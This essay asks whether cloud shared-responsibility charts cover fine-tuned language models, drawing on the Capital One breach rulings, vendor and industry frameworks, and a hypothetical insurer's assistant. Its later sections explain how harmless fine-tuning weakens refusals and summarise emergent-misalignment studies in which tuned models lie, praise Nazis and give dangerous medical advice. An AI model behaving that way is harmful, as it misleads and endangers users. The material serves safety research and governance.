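# Does the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model Break Down for Fine-Tuned Models?

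## How cloud responsibility is divided and where fine-tuning enters

Cloud computing is the rental of computers, storage and software over the internet. Its security depends on both the provider that owns the machines and the customer that rents them, so cloud providers publish a *shared responsibility model* that divides security duties between the two. They usually draw it as a chart of layers, with the provider responsible for the lower layers, such as buildings and hardware, and the customer for the upper ones, such as data and user accounts. Cloud providers now also rent out AI models, and some let customers train a model further on their own data, which is called *fine-tuning*. Fine-tuning is hard to place on this chart because the customer's data changes the AI model that the provider supplied.

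### Infrastructure, platform and software

How responsibility is divided between the provider and the customer depends on what the customer rents. Microsoft, which runs the Azure cloud, sorts services into three delivery models. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents bare machines. The provider protects the hardware, and the customer installs security updates for the operating system. With platform as a service, the provider also installs those updates, while the customer writes an application that runs on the platform and is responsible for flaws in its code. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished program, such as webmail. The provider fixes flaws in the program, and the customer decides which employees get an account.

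Some duties always stay with the customer. Microsoft gives the example of classifying data by sensitivity. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cyber-security agency, warns small businesses that they cannot outsource the risk of theft or loss of their data, whichever service they rent. It advises them to choose services in which the provider does most of the work, since providers typically have more resources and more control. It also acknowledges that responsibilities often overlap. For example, if an employee accidentally deletes a file, recovering it depends on whether the provider has a backup, how recent it is, and whether the customer can restore it without help. If the two parties haven't settled this beforehand, each may assume that the other is responsible.

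Three conditions make such a division workable, and the charts mostly assume them. The first is *separation*, meaning that the customer cannot alter the provider's part. A careless customer may make its own files public, but this does not change the software that keeps one tenant's machines apart from another's. The second is *control*, meaning that each duty has a single party able to carry it out. For example, only the provider can replace a faulty disk, and only the customer knows which of its employees have resigned. The third is *evidence*, meaning that each side can find out whether the other has done its part. Customers do not inspect data centres themselves, so they rely on documents. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests asking a provider for its assessment under a national scheme of registered security assessors, which is one of several kinds of audit report in use.

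### The Capital One breach

Even ordinary cloud computing does not always meet these conditions. In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon employee, copied the personal data of about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada who had applied for credit cards from the bank Capital One. The bank kept the data on Amazon's cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

The attack passed through systems run by both Capital One and AWS. Capital One had misconfigured its web application firewall, a program that filters traffic to a website. Krebs on Security (2019) explained that an outsider could use a well-known method, server-side request forgery, to trick the firewall's server into running commands it should have refused. The intruder used the firewall to obtain temporary credentials from AWS's "metadata" service, which issues them to servers in its cloud. The customer decides what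 such credentials allow, and Capital One had given its firewall permission to list and read the files in any of its data stores.

On the usual chart, this is the customer's error. Amazon immediately took that position, and a spokesperson said in a statement that Ramel (2019) reproduced that its cloud had "functioned as designed" and the intruder had come in through a misconfigured application. Plaintiffs who later sued alleged that the method was notorious and that Amazon had built no protection against it into its systems, according to a summary of the complaint in *New Class Action Over 2019 Capital One Data Breach*. Nobody suggested that Capital One had altered Amazon's software, so separation held. The dispute was about control, because if the plaintiffs were right, either company could have blocked the intrusion.

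In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. The OCC (2020) faulted the bank for failing to assess the risks properly before it moved major operations to the public cloud, and for failing to correct the deficiencies promptly. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020), adds that the bank's internal audit had missed "numerous weaknesses" in its cloud management. The OCC's announcement addresses only the bank's failures and does not mention Amazon. That is weak evidence that Amazon was not at fault, since the OCC's case was against a bank it supervises, but it does show that a regulated customer cannot excuse its failures to its regulator by blaming its provider.

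People affected by the Capital One breach filed more than 60 lawsuits in the United States, which a federal court in Virginia heard together. Capital One and its cloud provider, Amazon, asked the judge to dismiss the case. He refused in large part on 18 September 2020, and Mealey's (2020), a legal news service, reported that claims of negligence, unjust enrichment and breach of contract could proceed, in part or in full, against both companies. Amazon then joined Capital One in asking him to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Joins Capital One to Question Court's Cloud Hack Ruling* (2020) reported the bank's argument that Virginia's negligence law had so far covered only physical injury. The judge declined to reconsider. Amazon next sought judgment without a trial, but the parties settled before he ruled on that motion. In *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2022),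 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia approved the $190 million settlement without ruling on whether Amazon had owed the cardholders anything.

In *Del Giudice v. Thompson* (2024), the Court of Appeal for Ontario upheld a decision to strike out the whole action, including the claims against Amazon, partly because the plaintiffs had drafted it so badly. The court also reasoned that the plaintiffs had not alleged that Amazon provided any service to them, and had not even known that it was involved. The plaintiffs compared Amazon to a manufacturer, which can be liable to a consumer it has never met. The court rejected the analogy because a manufacturer makes a physical product that then injures its end user, whereas these plaintiffs were claiming purely financial loss.

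The Quebec Superior Court reached the opposite result in *Royer c. Capital One Bank (Canada Branch)* (2023). Amazon argued that it had no legal relationship with the cardholders because it had dealt only with the bank, but the judge let the class action proceed against both companies. The Quebec Court of Appeal's 2025 judgment in the same case records two of his grounds for finding an arguable fault by Amazon. One was Quebec's statute on personal information in the private sector, and the other was a partnership in which Amazon and Capital One had set up a monitoring program called Cloud Custodian. According to the plaintiffs, the companies had developed the program jointly, and it failed to reveal the breach for almost four months, until an outsider's message alerted the bank. Amazon did not contest the finding of arguable fault on appeal. Its last attempt to stop the action failed on 19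 March 2026, when the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear it in *Michael Royer, et al. v. Capital One Bank (Canada Branch)*.

The Quebec rulings establish little about blame, since a plaintiff at this stage needs only an arguable case. But the provider and customer built the monitoring tool Cloud Custodian together, so it fits in neither column of the chart. This joint work helped bring the provider into court.

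### What fine-tuning changes

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, and a fixed program that combines them with the user's text to compute which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. The model has no separate list of rules, so training it to refuse dangerous requests adjusts the same weights that encode grammar and general knowledge, and fine-tuning adjusts those weights again.

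Fine-tuning by examples starts from a file of prompts, each paired with the answer that the customer wants. For each prompt, the training program computes the probability that the model assigns to each successive piece of that answer. It then adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities to get a penalty. A piece with a probability of 0.2 adds about 1.61 to the penalty, while one with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69. For every weight that it may change, the program calculates which direction would lower the penalty and moves the weight a small step that way. It repeats this across the whole file, often several times. Nothing in the procedure confines the effect to the subject of the examples, and the penalty covers only the customer's file, so other changes to the model go unmeasured unless somebody tests for them.

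Fine-tuning by reward needs no ready-made answers. The model produces its own, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI offered this for o4-mini, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1* describes programmable graders that could score style, accuracy or security, alone or in combination. The customer therefore influences the model through the scoring rule. If the rule omits something, training can push the model in a direction nobody specified, and there is no bad example to find afterwards. VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini* describes the result as a new version of OpenAI's model, adapted to the customer, which makes it difficult to treat as only OpenAI's or only the customer's.

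Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, and the host would have to store a full copy for each customer. A common alternative is to train an *adapter*, a small set of extra numbers that corrects the original weights. In the best-known kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the original weights stay fixed during training. A table of weights, *W*, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 numbers, and a large model has many such tables. An adapter of rank 16 adds two thin tables, *A* with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and *B* with 4,096 rows and 16 columns.

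| | Size | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Original table *W* | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Thin table *A* | 16 × 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Thin table *B* | 4,096 × 16 | 65,536 |
| Adapter, *A* and *B* together | | 131,072 (0.78% of *W*) |

When the model runs, *A* reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 16, *B* expands those 16 back to 4,096, and the model adds the result to the output of *W*, which is equivalent to replacing *W* with *W* + *BA*. At two bytes per number, *W* takes up about 34 megabytes and the adapter (*A* and *B* together) about a quarter of a megabyte, so a host can keep one base model in memory and switch adapters for each customer.

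The customer can change more than one per cent of the model, because the product *BA* is itself a full table of 4,096 by 4,096, and adding it can shift all 16.8 million entries of *W*. The low rank limits how varied the shifts can be, but not how many weights they reach or how large they are.

Whether fine-tuning preserves separation depends on whether one means the base model or the tuned one. An adapter leaves the base model unchanged for every other customer, so an insurer's training cannot spoil a hospital's model. A defender of the existing division can fairly say that separation was always meant to do this, and that the host can detach the adapter and recover the base model exactly. But the customer's own users always use the base model and adapter combined. When an application crashes on a rented machine, an engineer can usually tell whether the application or the operating system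 was at fault, because they are distinct programs with a defined interface. A tuned model has no such interface, because the provider's weights and the customer's adapter combine at many points before the model produces a single word.

### Three arrangements

Who controls what depends on where the training happens. In the simplest arrangement, the customer uploads a file to the model developer's platform, and the developer trains the model and serves the result without releasing the weights. In another, a cloud host tunes and serves a model that a different company developed. In a third, the customer downloads an *open-weight model*, one whose weights are available to anyone who accepts the licence, and trains it on rented machines.

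| | Developer tunes its own model | Cloud host tunes another company's model | Customer tunes an open-weight model on rented machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training, including safety training | Developer | Developer | Developer, before release |
| Training examples or grader | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Training software | Developer; customer chooses some settings | Cloud host; customer chooses some settings | Customer |
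| Possession of the tuned weights | Developer | Cloud host | Customer |
| Filters on what goes in and comes out | Developer and customer | Cloud host and customer | Customer |
| Power to withdraw the tuned model | Developer | Cloud host, subject to its terms with the developer | Customer |

The old two-column chart, which divides responsibility between provider and customer, best fits fine-tuning on rented machines, at least for the cloud host. As with any infrastructure service, the host supplies the hardware and the customer answers for what runs on it. But the chart leaves out a third party, the model's developer, whose safety training the customer may have weakened. There are also three parties when a cloud host tunes another company's model. The host runs the training but did not design the base model, while the developer knows the base model but may never see the customer's file. The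 chart has the right number of columns only when the developer and host are the same company, and that provider holds nearly everything except the examples and the knowledge of what they are for.

That last arrangement is becoming less available. OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning for its GPT-3.5 model in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. It is now closing the service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Sawers (2026) reports in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* that the company says more advanced models have reduced the need for it.

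OpenAI will keep running existing tuned models after its training service ends, each until its base model is retired. For generally available models, it promises at least six months' notice of retirement, unless safety or compliance concerns require less. It has scheduled one group, including tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and o4-mini, for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Questions of responsibility will therefore continue for some time after the service ends, until a date the customer does not choose.

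OpenAI's notice covers only its own platform, and other companies have sold fine-tuning on their own terms. Microsoft has tuned OpenAI's models for Azure customers, and in 2024 Amazon began offering tuning of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku on its Bedrock service. Google has tuned its own Gemini models on its own cloud, so it is both developer and host. Specialist firms such as Together AI tune open-weight models for customers who do not want to manage the machines. Hosts add and drop models often, so any of these models may no longer be open to tuning in December 2026. Open-weight models are the most durable option, because a developer cannot recall copies that customers have already downloaded.

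### A hypothetical case: the insurer's claims assistant

Suppose an insurer wants a chat assistant that answers policyholders the way its claims department does. It collects 6,000 past replies to claims, pairs each with the letter that prompted it, and uploads the file to a developer that offers hosted fine-tuning. The developer's system accepts the file, trains an adapter and serves the tuned model. For some weeks the assistant handles claims well. Then a policyholder who has been asking about a stolen car mentions mould in her bathroom, and the assistant recommends mixing two household cleaners that together give off a toxic gas. She follows the advice and is ill for several days.

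None of the 6,000 replies concerns cleaning products. The insurer's staff wrote them in good faith, no intruder tampered with the file, and the developer's machines ran the job without error. Researchers call harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the subject of the training data *emergent misalignment*, but a single bad answer does not prove that this happened, and nobody has yet asked the base model the same question. The insurer has the replies and the record of the conversation but not the weights, which the developer holds along with the training file. The developer had no particular reason to expect that a claims assistant would ever discuss mould.

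## Where published responsibility charts place a fine-tuned model

To find out who should have caught the bad advice, the insurer might start with the responsibility charts that cloud companies and industry bodies publish for AI. These cover models, prompts and training data as well as the items in the older cloud charts. Most mention fine-tuning, but they divide responsibility for it differently and often don't make clear who should check how the tuned model behaves.

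### The cloud companies' charts

Microsoft divides an AI service into three layers. The platform layer runs the model, the application layer connects it to users and other software, and the usage layer covers what people do with it. Microsoft puts a model's weights in the platform layer. The Microsoft e-book *AI security and Zero Trust* also lists tuning there, next to model safety and the governance of training data.

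An organisation that brings its own model to rented infrastructure must secure that model itself, while users of Copilot, Microsoft's finished assistant, leave the model to Microsoft. Hosted fine-tuning usually runs on a platform service, which falls between these cases, and Microsoft's guidance on it is inconsistent. The company's *Artificial Intelligence overview* lists tuning among the responsibilities that Microsoft shares with platform customers, but a few paragraphs later it states that customers on both infrastructure and platform services "own" the design and implementation of their models, including fine-tuning.

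The two statements are compatible if the customer is responsible for the choice to tune and for the examples, while Microsoft secures the training environment. Microsoft lists securing that environment among its own duties on platform services, but it does not spell out this split. It advises customers to try finished products first, then platform services, and to build custom models only if they have deep expertise in data science, security, privacy and ethics. The insurer could reasonably conclude that more customisation brings more responsibility, but it could not tell exactly which tests it was supposed to run.

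The *AI Security Scoping Matrix* from Amazon Web Services (AWS) sorts projects into five scopes, according to how much of the model and its data the customer owns. An employee who asks a public chatbot for marketing ideas is in Scope 1, and a company that trains a model from scratch is in Scope 5. Fine-tuning another company's model is in Scope 4. AWS describes the result as a "new, enhanced model" and gives the example of one that summarises patient records in the style doctors expect.

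Most of the advice specific to Scope 4 concerns data. A model cannot restrict access to particular facts it learned in training, so AWS tells customers to classify a tuned model at the highest sensitivity level of any data used to train it. Only people with clearance for that level should be able to query it. The insurer would therefore have to treat its claims assistant as confidentially as the most sensitive letter used to train it. If someone exercises the right to erasure under European privacy law, the only fully effective remedy is to delete that person's data from the training set and train a new version.

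AWS also asks Scope 4 customers to carry out threat modelling, a structured review of what could go wrong, and to include AI safety in it. The main threat AWS discusses is *prompt injection*, text written to manipulate the model into misbehaving. It does not tell anyone to check whether tuning has made the model less safe. The matrix is also hard to use for dividing duties because it mostly lists what the customer should do.

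The *Shared Responsibility Model* from Nscale, a cloud company that sells AI computing, is more detailed, with 17 rows that apply to its fine-tuning service. The customer is responsible for six, including the content and quality of the training data, the settings of the training job, and legal compliance. Nscale is responsible for eight, including the base model's weights, the machines and software that run the training, and dataset storage. They share the other three, which are encryption in transit, billing and usage monitoring, and incident response.

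None of the 17 rows covers the tuned model's weights or its behaviour. Nscale might argue that the behaviour follows from the training data, and it states that it cannot see the substance of the customer's decisions and cannot assume responsibility for them. That argument would make sense if the insurer had uploaded dangerous advice, but it had not, so the row on "training data content and quality" fits the failure poorly. The row on incident response would at least oblige both companies to act once the policyholder complained.

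### The Cloud Security Alliance's five roles

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security standards, assigns duties to roles. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines five of them:

- A *model provider* develops, trains and distributes models, including fine-tuned ones.
- An *orchestrated service provider* runs platforms that integrate and govern models.
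- An *application provider* builds applications for end users.
- An *AI customer* consumes AI services, platforms or applications.
- A *cloud service provider* supplies the underlying infrastructure.

The current version has 247 controls, each a security objective that someone has to meet. Thirteen of them are in the Model Security domain (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). The Alliance also publishes separate guidelines for each role.

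The model provider is responsible for much of the technical work around tuning. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells it to scan a model after fine-tuning, in case the training data or environment has introduced an attack, and to record a new checksum, a kind of digital fingerprint, whenever the model changes. The model provider and the cloud service provider share responsibility for securing the training pipeline.

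The Cloud Security Alliance marks ten of the 13 Model Security controls "Not Applicable" in its guidelines for AI customers. It explains that one of them, on hardening a model against attack, does not apply because the customer "does not train the model" and has no access to it. This is only partly true of the insurer, which has no access to the weights but did choose the training examples and start the training job. For the other three controls, the Alliance asks the customer to obtain evidence of the model's integrity, agree on service levels, and assess the risks of any open models it uses.

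However, the insurer has also built a chat assistant for its policyholders, which makes it look like an application provider. Application providers share responsibility for ten of the 13 controls, including continuous monitoring and the analysis of possible attacks. They must also help check that a model's documentation still matches the model. The Cloud Security Alliance includes "full model behavior validation" in this work and calls for further checks after updates, such as a change in training data. This comes closer than anything in the cloud companies' charts to requiring someone to test a tuned model's behaviour, but it applies to model providers, orchestrated service providers and application providers alike.

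The insurer's share of the Model Security controls therefore rises from three to ten if it calls itself an application provider. The Alliance expects the companies involved to settle such questions themselves, since a separate control requires them to document who owns each of the other controls. The matrix is useful as a list of jobs, but an insurer and a model developer that had never discussed how to divide them could each interpret it in their own favour.

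### CoSAI's rule of one accountable party

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, tries to remove this kind of ambiguity. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0*, which CoSAI's governing board approved on 26 May 2026, states that each component and each activity should have "exactly one accountable party".

The rule relies on the distinction between *responsible* and *accountable* from RACI charts, a management tool whose initials stand for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. The responsible party does the work, and the accountable party answers for the result. For example, a bookkeeper may be responsible for preparing a company's accounts while the finance director is accountable for them. Several people can be responsible for a task, but only one should be accountable.

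CoSAI gives the example of an attacker who uses prompt injection to make a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to such prompts and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud platform is accountable for keeping tenants apart, and the application developer for checking inputs and limiting which data the chatbot can reach. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data. The parties can then ask which controls failed and who must fix each one, instead of arguing about whose fault the incident was. The method suits this incident because an investigator can examine each of the four controls separately.

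Fine-tuning is harder to separate in this way. CoSAI's table for AI platforms includes these rows:

| Activity | Model provider | Cloud or platform provider | Application developer | End user or organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and customisation | Accountable | Support | Responsible | Support |
| Model safety and security systems | Accountable | Support | Support | Not involved |
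| AI computing infrastructure | Support | Accountable | Support | Not involved |

CoSAI divides duties by what the customer rents. For managed platforms such as Azure AI Services and Amazon Bedrock, it makes the customer responsible for "fine-tuning decisions" and managing training data. The provider supplies the catalogue of models, the computing power and basic guardrails. For finished software, the provider is responsible for any fine-tuning it offers, although the customer still selects training data. A customer that rents only the machines has "full accountability" for the model's behaviour.

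The two entries for managed platforms can both be right. The insurer would be responsible because it decides to tune and chooses the file, and the model provider would be accountable for the outcome. But the model provider would then answer for another company's decisions. If a cloud host tunes another company's model, the developer might be accountable for training on a file it has never seen. The insurer would also become fully accountable if it moved the same 6,000 replies and an open-weight model from a managed platform to rented machines. It would then control the training software and the filters too, which is a reason for the change, but the examples and their effect on the weights could be identical.

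A more basic difficulty is working out who the model provider is. CoSAI defines application developers as those who use models without modifying them or perform "light customization", such as prompt engineering (careful wording of the instructions) or retrieval (supplying relevant documents along with the question). Neither changes the weights. The insurer modifies its model more than this, so it is not a typical application developer. Model providers are those who "develop, train, evaluate, and tune" models, including models adapted to a particular field, which could well describe the insurer. But CoSAI adds that the role includes those who significantly modify existing models "for distribution", and the insurer does not distribute anything, so it is not a typical model provider either.

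The label matters because it determines who is accountable under the table. If the insurer is an application developer, the company that trained the base model is accountable for the tuning. If the insurer has become a model provider, it is accountable itself, and CoSAI would also expect it to produce documentation of the training data, bias evaluations, the results of tests in which people deliberately attack the model, and a model card describing the model's intended uses and limits. Few insurers have written such documents. CoSAI could close the gap by adding a sentence about customers who tune a model for their own use, but it would first have to decide who should be accountable.

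The framework also does not always assign a single accountable party. In its list of the evidence each layer requires, CoSAI names both the cloud provider and the model provider as accountable for the platform layer. This may not break the rule, since a layer contains several components and each could still have one accountable party. Highly autonomous AI agents are a clearer exception, because CoSAI gives the supplier of the agent platform and the application developer "shared accountability" for how the agent behaves. It does not extend this to tuned models, although their behaviour also depends on the work of two companies.

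CoSAI's framework identifies who is accountable and what evidence should show it, but leaves liability, enforcement and remedies to regulation, contracts and governance policy. CoSAI advises organisations to write the consequences of a failure into their contracts. Even if the model provider were clearly accountable for the claims assistant, the framework would not entitle the injured policyholder to compensation from the provider.

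### The assumption in machine-learning research

Researchers who design defences for fine-tuning services start from a much simpler division. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) says that hosted fine-tuning places "complete responsibility for ensuring safety on the service provider", and *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the burden "squarely" on the provider. Both papers note that the provider hosts the tuned model and delivers its responses through an interface, and warn that the provider could be legally liable if the model produces harmful content.

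Neither paper argues for this position at any length. It appears in the description of the attacker and the defender that a security experiment needs, and making the provider the defender is a natural choice because only the provider can change the training procedure. SafeGrad is a good example of what that control allows. At each training step it computes two directions in which to move the weights. One improves the model's performance on the customer's examples, and the other keeps its responses to harmful prompts close to those of the original model. If the two conflict, SafeGrad removes the conflicting part of the customer's direction:

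*g*′ = *g* − (*g* · *a* / ‖*a*‖²) *a*

Here *g* is the customer's direction and *a* is the safety direction. Suppose a toy model has two weights, with *g* = (3, −1) and *a* = (0, 1). The customer's examples push the second weight down, while the safety direction pushes it up. The formula changes *g* to (3, 0), so training still moves the first weight as the customer wants but no longer pushes the second one down. SafeGrad then adds the safety direction to the result and updates the weights.

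Yi and colleagues tested SafeGrad on Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google, using 1,000 training examples, of which 10% were harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe responses to 51% of harmful test prompts. With SafeGrad, it did so for 3.9%, and accuracy on the customer's task fell only from 94.2% to 93.6%. A customer who only uploads a file could not have made this change to the training.

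The result is good evidence that a provider can prevent some harm that a customer can't, but it does not show that the provider should bear complete responsibility. The experiment concerns a customer whose file contains harmful examples. When the file contained none, Yi and colleagues found almost no conflict between the two directions. SafeGrad's correction would probably have had little to remove from the insurer's file, although the added safety direction might still have helped. The provider also knows less than the insurer about who will use the assistant and what they are likely to ask.

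### A defence of the charts

A defender of the charts could compare a tuned model to the customer's own code on a managed platform, where the customer is responsible for the bugs. The insurer chose the examples, and the provider only ran the job. The insurer cannot read the resulting weights, but companies are routinely responsible for purchased software whose source code they have never seen, so they test it before use. AWS places fine-tuning next to full ownership, and Microsoft states that customers own it, both of which fit this view.

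The comparison is fair for failures within the task the customer set. If the insurer's old replies misstated its policy on stolen cars and the assistant repeated the mistake, the insurer should answer for it, much as it would for a bug in its own program. The comparison is less convincing for the advice about cleaning products, because another company trained the model that gave it and the insurer's examples never mentioned the subject. An uploaded application contains the customer's instructions to the machine, whereas an adapter only modifies weights the provider supplied and does nothing without them.

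Defenders of the charts can also argue that these documents allocate tasks, not blame. Microsoft explains that security responsibilities generally lie with whoever performs the task, and CoSAI expressly leaves liability to others. If the charts allocate only tasks, a row for the tuned model's behaviour doesn't belong in them, because behaviour is an outcome rather than a task. Most of the work that produces the behaviour does have an owner. The customer selects the examples, the host secures the training, and one or both filter the model's output.

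The charts are meant to assign tasks, not to settle who pays, but most of them do not clearly assign the task of testing a tuned model on subjects outside its training data. Microsoft tells customers to validate AI-generated outputs, without saying whether this means testing the model before use or reviewing its answers afterwards. CoSAI gives "model evaluation" to platform customers but lists it alongside vendor selection, which suggests it means choosing a base model. The Cloud Security Alliance spreads the work over three roles, and Nscale does not list it. The insurer and the developer could both have done everything Nscale's chart assigns them without anyone asking the assistant about mould. A chart could assign this test in one extra row, provided the party it named had the access and knowledge to carry it out.

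| Source | Where it places fine-tuning | Nearest it comes to assigning the tuned model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | On platform services, shared in one passage and the customer's in another | Customer validates outputs |
| AWS | Scope 4 of 5, close to full customer ownership | Customer includes AI safety in threat modelling |
| Nscale | Customer has the data and job settings; Nscale has the base weights and training system | No row |
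| Cloud Security Alliance | Model provider scans the tuned model and helps the cloud provider secure the training | Model, orchestrated service and application providers all validate behaviour |
| CoSAI | On managed platforms, model provider accountable and application developer responsible; customer makes "fine-tuning decisions" | Model provider accountable for safety systems on managed platforms; customer fully accountable on rented machines |
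| Liu and colleagues; Yi and colleagues | Service provider trains and hosts the model | Service provider bears the responsibility for safety |

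## How customer training changes a model's safety behaviour

Experiments since 2023 show that training a model on one task can change how it behaves on others, so it is worth testing the insurer's assistant on mould even though it was trained on claims letters. Harmless training examples can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. A narrow set of bad examples can produce emergent misalignment, in which the model gives harmful answers to ordinary questions on unrelated subjects. The strength of both effects depends on the base model as well as the customer's data.

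### Why training on one task affects others

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is expensive, so providers do not normally repeat it after a customer fine-tunes the model. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) point out in *SafeTuneBed* that a provider of hosted fine-tuning therefore implicitly assumes the model will still refuse such requests after training on the customer's data.

Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its safety behaviour. It adjusts the same weights as the safety training did, but penalises the model only for errors on the customer's file. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) notes that a harmless file contains neither harmful content nor examples of refusals. If training on such a file causes the model to explain how to build a weapon when asked, the penalty doesn't change, so the procedure doesn't correct it.

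A toy model with two weights shows how this can happen. Both weights start at 1, and the model refuses a dangerous request whenever its refusal score, 2*w*₁ + *w*₂, is above 2.5. The score starts at 3, so the model refuses. The customer wants direct answers to claims letters, and directness depends on *w*₂ − *w*₁, so training lowers *w*₁ and raises *w*₂ by equal amounts. When they reach 0.4 and 1.6, the refusal score falls to 2.4 and the model answers the dangerous request, although no training example resembled it.

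In another base model, refusals might depend on *w*₁ + 2*w*₂. This score also starts at 3, but the same training raises it to 3.6, so the model refuses more readily. The customer's file and the change in the weights are the same in both cases. The models differ only in how the developer's earlier training made refusals depend on those weights.

Researchers disagree about what happens in real models, which have billions of weights. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations. One is that a safe model's weights lie in a "safe basin", a region where the model behaves safely, and that training pushes them out when the best weights for the task differ from the best weights for safety. Another concerns how similar the customer's data is to the data used in safety training. Yi and colleagues, whose SafeGrad method checks each training step for conflict between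 the task and safety goals, found almost no conflict when the customer's file was harmless. Direct conflict is therefore unlikely to explain every case, and some of the damage may occur because nothing in the training stops the weights from drifting.

### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and, through OpenAI's hosted service, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their harmless datasets included Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5.

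Both models became less safe after training on harmless examples, though the decline was smaller than after training on harmful ones. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models may have partly forgotten their safety training, or that rewarding helpfulness during training may weaken a model's tendency to refuse. They warned that a company adapting a model for a school might trust its original safeguards and never notice that they had weakened. They also found that deliberately removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning was cheap and effective.

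Researchers have since found the same effect in newer models and with narrower data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GSM8K is a useful test because arithmetic has little to do with dangerous requests. As in 2023, training on harmful data reduced safety more than training on harmless data did.

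The largest figure comes from models that take spoken input. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) covers three models and four harmless datasets. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from single digits to as much as 87.12%. That is probably closer to a worst case than to a typical customer's result, because the researchers chose the harmless recordings by a measure of similarity, not at random. They also found that the tuned models could still detect harmful requests internally but no longer refused them.

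Laboratory experiments do not show how often this happens to models that people share. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, November 2026) reports an audit of tuned models from public repositories. It compares each tuned model with the developer's version on five sets of safety tests, which include harmful requests and attempts to trick the model into misbehaving. The safety score is 100 minus the percentage of tests that produced an unsafe answer.

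| Base model | Safety score of developer's version | Tuned models tested | Average safety score after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.8 | 8 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.0 | 4 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.6 | 4 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.0 | 4 | 52.7 |

On average, safety fell in two families and rose slightly in the other two, but individual models varied widely. Among the tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, one for programming lost 13.5 points, while one for calling software functions gained 18.5. The function-calling version also refused far more harmless requests, so it was not simply a better model. Its behaviour resembles that of the toy model whose refusal score went up.

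The audit cannot be used to estimate how common safety loss is, because Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models rather than a random sample and deliberately included some that their makers had tuned to be unsafe. In the Llama-3.2-1B family, they also counted Meta's original model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, as a customer's tune. Without it, the average loss in that family falls from 4.9 points to about 3.1. The scoring is also noisy, as the three AI judges all agreed on the label for only 22.4% of answers. The audit is still good evidence against assuming either that tuning always makes a model less safe or that safety carries over unchanged.

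These studies are hard to combine into one rate because they measure different things. Hossain and colleagues looked at 24 methods for protecting safety during fine-tuning and found that researchers had tested over 60% of them on a combination of datasets that nobody else used. Some tests count every answer without a refusal phrase as unsafe, while others use a second model to judge the content.

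Weaker refusals are also a poor explanation for what happened to the insurer's policyholder. She asked how to deal with mould, a question any model should answer, and the assistant's failure was in what it recommended.

### The insecure-code experiments

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a different kind of failure, which they called emergent misalignment. *Nature* published a version of their work in January 2026. They fine-tuned models on about 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them about the flaws.

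The tuned models behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which four of the original researchers co-wrote, lists praise for Nazis, lies in response to factual questions and dangerous medical advice among the results. The training data contained no examples of these behaviours.

Two control datasets helped to narrow down the cause:

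| Training set | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment on the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary programming help | Code with a security flaw, without warning | Yes |
| Secure | The same help | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code, for a stated legitimate purpose | The same flawed code as in the insecure set | No |

The secure set shows that training on programming was not enough to cause the problem. The educational set shows that the flawed code was not enough either, since its answers were identical to those in the insecure set. Betley and colleagues suggested that a teacher's request gives the assistant an innocent reason to write flawed code. Without such a request, the answers look more like the work of someone who wants to harm the user. A reviewer who read only the answers could not tell the educational set from the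 insecure one.

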